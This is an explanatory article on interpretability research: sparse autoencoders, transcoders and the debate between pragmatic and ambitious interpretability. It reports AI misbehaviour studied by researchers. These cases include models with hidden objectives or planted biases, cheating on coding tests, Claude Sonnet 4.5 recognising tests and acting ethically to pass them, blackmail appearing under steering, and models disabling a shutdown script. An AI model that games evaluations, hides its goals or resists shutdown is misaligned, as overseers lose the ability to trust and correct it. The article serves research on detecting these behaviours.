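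Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed feature does less harm in discovery. A researcher who finds a possible cause of clicks can test it on the headlines without using the SAE again. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but it may still have led the researcher to a useful hypothesis.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) examines whether a language model represents which people and things it has learned about. SAEs are a natural way to discover such a concept, but once someone has thought to look for it, they can also label familiar and unfamiliar names and train a probe.

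The best-known test of discovery was Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But Marks, who led the work on the game, later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The teams' success is therefore weak evidence that the task needed SAEs.

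The same thing happened when researchers used SAEs to find faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE feature for question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. They then found the same fault with an ordinary probe by looking at which tokens in a large body of text activated it most.

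Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test of whether such tools help discover hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the rate to 58% by having a helper model write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. This tool did not use the model's internals.

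SAEs did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. They raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 by pointing it to features about AI governance. With two of the tools that used only prompts, the agent succeeded in 15. For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE turned up features about programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant. A more capable investigator might have understood them. Models with a deliberately planted behaviour may also differ from those that develop one on their own.

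The distinction between discovery and detection fits the comparisons with linear probes well, but it does not imply that SAEs will beat every other method of discovery. It also leaves out removing a known concept when no labels are available, a use that Marks considers important. Marks and others had used SAE features to remove gender from a classifier of biographies without any data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later worked well too, which makes the example less impressive. Still, whether labels are available may be a better guide to when SAEs are worth trying than whether the concept is known.

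### SAEs, transcoders and neurons in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs to explore models. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses SAE features to compare explanations of why a model might behave differently when monitored. But in 2026 SAEs also faced new competition from the neurons they were supposed to replace.

Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. A transcoder, which is related to the SAE, learns to predict this block's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because they assume single neurons are too muddled for this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges that assumption. According to the summary in Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), circuits made of ordinary neurons can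 in some settings be as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of learned features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the features were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, such copies made up 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

The researchers also tried keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and adding a small trained correction. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the MLP with a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately.

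Transcoders still did better than neurons on rare and specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked what activated them most strongly. The transcoder feature's strongest activations were on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never were. Neurons also still respond to several unrelated things when weakly active.

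Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the copies of neurons are the only features that reliably reappear when a transcoder is trained again from a different random start. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were copies of neurons. In one with a million features, 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared were copies, which is fewer than half. Those 22,000 were only about 2% of its features, so two large transcoders trained on the same model would have mostly different features.

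## The argument between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The disappointing results for SAEs raised the larger question of whether researchers should still try to reverse-engineer whole networks. On 1 December 2025, six days before the San Diego workshop, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published its post urging more researchers to switch to pragmatic interpretability. This approach means choosing problems for their value to safety, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring success on objective tasks that researchers can run on today's models. Nanda made the same case that week in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

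Ambitious interpretability aims for a faithful and nearly complete account of how a network works. The team had pursued that aim itself and did not ask others to stop. It argued that ambitious work should be one of several approaches, and that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

One of its reasons was that models had begun to do things that worry safety researchers, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, so researchers could now study these behaviours directly. Another was that complete reverse engineering still looked far off. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. Also, when researchers switch off one component of a network, others partly take over its job, which hides what that component did.

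The team suspects that a network contains some understandable structure, which drives the broad outline of its behaviour, and many messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Past successes came from the understandable part. If this is right, partial understanding is fairly easy to reach, but completing it would take enormous effort.

A year before the team changed course, Tan (2024) explained a similar move in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Tan was more interested in what goals and beliefs a model has than in how it stores a particular fact.

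### The method, step by step

The team's aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to turn out well. It recommends working roughly in this order:

1. Choose a goal that matters for safety and suits the skills of interpretability researchers. One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them.
2. Find a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that tracks the goal. Researchers should ask whether success on it would really convince them that they had come closer to the goal.
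3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Another is prefilling, where the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, for instance "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. New methods come in only when these fail.
4. If there is no obvious proxy task, explore freely in a realistic setting, but set a time limit. The team aims for two weeks and advises extending the limit no more than once.
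5. Validate what the exploration found with a prediction that could turn out wrong. The prediction should be about something other than interpretability concepts. Showing that a vector makes blackmail more common is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature looks as if it represents tests.

The team supervised a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin that began with exploration. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of thought, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model also backtracked fairly well. They guessed that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack.

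To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when a steering vector should make the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for the guess, and they got it without tracing a circuit.

### The hidden misbehaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The post's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's team, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before releasing the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

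Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In Nanda's paraphrase, one prompt told the model that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. The vector v is the difference between the activations on the two prompts, and the researchers subtracted it while the model worked:

v = a(test) − a(real)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activation, h′ is the activation after steering, and α sets the steering strength. The model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with the vector subtracted. Nanda said in the talk that the field's long effort to reach near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

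The 8% figure is Google DeepMind's summary. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model, covers the experiment in honeypot scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave, and in longer, multi-turn audits. Transformer's news article on the card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, describes the result more cautiously, reporting that steering made the model mention tests much less often and that misaligned behaviour increased "in some cases". Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, also wrote that misaligned responses sometimes increased.

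SAEs get more credit in these accounts than Nanda gave them. According to Hua, the researchers steered with SAE features as well as contrasting prompts. They had also found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" became stronger during training. The simple vector worked best for suppressing the concept, but SAEs seem to have helped the researchers notice it, much as they did better at discovery than at detection in other tests.

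The experiment is strong evidence that the 0% score was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the true rate was 8%. Google DeepMind's team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, so a rate measured on them may not carry over to ordinary use. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would cause some of the bad behaviour that the subtraction appeared to uncover. The team raised this possibility and thought it unlikely.

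Lindsey gave another reason for caution. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. With those vectors, the model may still have recognised the tests without mentioning them, or the vector that did produce blackmail may have had some additional effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the steering allowed researchers to evaluate the model's "actual behaviour", but the evidence does not support a claim that strong.

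It is also unclear how much of the model's apparent improvement came from recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this partly explained its low deception rates. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognising tests was not the main cause, because the model had also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it could not tell it was being tested.

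Later models continued to recognise tests. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic said it would not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, because that model recognised them too. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

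### A shutdown problem that needed no internals

In the post's second case, which did not involve activations, researchers had a model solve maths problems on a computer, asking for each new problem in turn. A message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished, but the model could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

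Google DeepMind's team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found a simpler explanation. The model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

Testing the prompt change matters more than reading the model's reasoning, because written reasoning can be a plausible story that does not match what the model computed, as Barez and colleagues warn. The team used the reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which it then tested by changing the prompt. The result applies to Gemini in this setting. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team guessed that models trained for coding might treat the script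 as a puzzle to solve, but it could not examine the Codex models.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A commenter on the post argued that asking in advance how research will pay off steers people away from basic discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially before working them out. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also describes the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue.

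Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The critic answered that without principled understanding, nobody can be confident that such work helps at all. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle this disagreement, because they leave out the many curious people whose work led nowhere.

The post's own main example, the Sonnet 4.5 project, is better evidence for curiosity. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not much help along the way. In this case, aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have spoiled the measurement, because the researchers could have kept trying vectors until one made the model behave badly.

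A project on the "assistant" character that chat models adopt followed the same pattern. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space that seemed to correspond to the character. They asked only afterwards whether steering along it could make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team attributes this record partly to the unusually good judgement of Lindsey's team and partly to its being among the first to study each new Anthropic model, when there is still plenty to find. It doubts that most researchers can count on either advantage.

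David Bau, who had opened the Vienna workshop, was asked in San Diego for his opinion on the post. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) recounts that he replied with the story of glassmaking in Venice, which in the 17th century was going through a change that reminded him of the field's own.

Proxy tasks may also stop measuring what researchers care about once researchers optimise for them. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which doing well on the task could fail to serve the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

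This is sensible advice, but it works only if somebody notices the gap. One commenter pointed out that prefilling may work now only because current models don't watch for it, so a method could do best on today's proxy task and still fail on the models that matter. They suggested training models to watch for prefilling and testing the methods on those. Another participant preferred to study such problems in real models where possible, because planted behaviour can be unrealistic.

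In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability researchers against black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, even though working with a model's internals takes extra effort. Yogesh worries that if beating those methods becomes the only recognised form of progress, work that explains a model without improving a safety measure will die out.

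Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, which train Claude to translate activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe things the activation does not contain. Yogesh concludes that the method could fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor.

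Google DeepMind's post had already partly answered this by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, its researchers had claimed that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and it does. A correct explanation does well on this kind of task, whether or not a prompt could have achieved the same effect. But the answer works only if reviewers and funders give credit for such predictions. According to the post, a paper that offers a new method should compare it with simple baselines, but these comparisons matter less when a paper offers an explanation.

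Another commenter thought the whole field deserved more doubt from the start. They had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and blamed a culture of hero worship. In the post, the team concedes part of this criticism. It says it spent much of 2024 improving SAE reconstruction scores and learned little from it, but could not have reached a confident verdict on SAEs without testing them on tasks.

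Chris Potts of Stanford gives a more general reason for caution in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts saw language generation grow from a niche topic into the centre of AI, and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to dominant, so he prefers to judge individual claims rather than dismiss a field. The record supports that approach here, since the sceptics were right that complete reverse engineering was a long way off, but steering and probes, which also use a model's internals, proved useful.

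### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published two days before the San Diego workshop. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer watch the program run and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model in this way would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either honest or scheming and waiting for its chance.

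Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working on future models without warning, whereas researchers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting the failure. Google DeepMind's team also wants its methods to work on future models, but relies on testing them on the best models available.

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback but would get it from measures of understanding, whereas Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks. This is probably the clearest disagreement between the two essays. One such measure of understanding replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from a written explanation of the feature, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest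 measures, so researchers have to start with looser measures and tighten them over time.

Gao's main evidence of progress is circuit sparsity, a way of training models from scratch so that their circuits are simple. The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's group found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

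Their test was also somewhat stricter. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activations in the rest of the model with average values. If those averages come from examples of the task, they can still carry information about it. Gao's group averaged over the model's general training text, which removes more of that information.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the new circuits come from models designed to have simple circuits. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing models, but does not expect circuit sparsity itself to scale to the largest models. The nearer target is a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a model might reveal patterns that make the next one easier to interpret.

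A sceptical commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since a large model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. Someone who looks up only the part relevant to a question still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If the aim is only better evidence than simple methods provide, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it might carry over better to very different AI systems.

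Another commenter defended the ambitious aim by arguing that if developers use warnings from a simple monitor, such as a probe, to correct a model, they may train it to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might let them find and fix the cause of the warnings, and might be harder to evade. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on the problem, though nobody has yet shown that the understanding would come in time.

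In 2026, some researchers drew on physics to pursue the ambitious aim. In April, the organisation PrincInt held a workshop on a programme called Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and the programme's supporters hope that similar statistical methods can describe a network's many interacting parts and support guarantees about how it might fail. One speaker presented networks whose layers multiply pairs of weighted sums, which makes them easier to reverse-engineer but modestly reduces their performance. The programme was still largely a plan, and its organisers had not published their roadmap.

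Barez and colleagues count pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. The other four are studying how models develop during training, predicting and controlling that development, testing whether models can explain themselves, and automating the analysis. Barez and colleagues also note that work on models built to be interpretable, like Gao's, has features of both the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, since changing a model's design is a practical step towards an ambitious goal.

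### The third workshop, in Seoul in 2026

The dispute shaped plans for the next workshop. In their proposal for ICML 2026 in Seoul, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that they had designed the programme to foster debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, alongside presentations of new methods. ICML (2026) accepted the proposal.

The call was as open as before. The organisers' announcement of 8 April, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited work on methods, tools, applications, evaluation and theory by 8 May. Decisions were due on 12 June, and the workshop was set for 10 or 11 July. Authors could submit papers already accepted by the main conference or under review for NeurIPS. Neither the announcement nor the proposal's abstract names any speakers or papers, so they are evidence of what the organisers intended but not of how the debate went.

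The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's site gives both sides a reason to attend, mentioning both the detection of deceptive behaviour and scientific mysteries that may stay out of reach unless researchers can look inside the black box. It lists six organisers, about half as many as in San Diego. Lee, Andy Arditi and Anna Soligo returned from the San Diego committee, and J Rosser of Oxford and Arcuschin joined. Nanda, the sixth, was the only one who had also helped to organise the workshop in Vienna.
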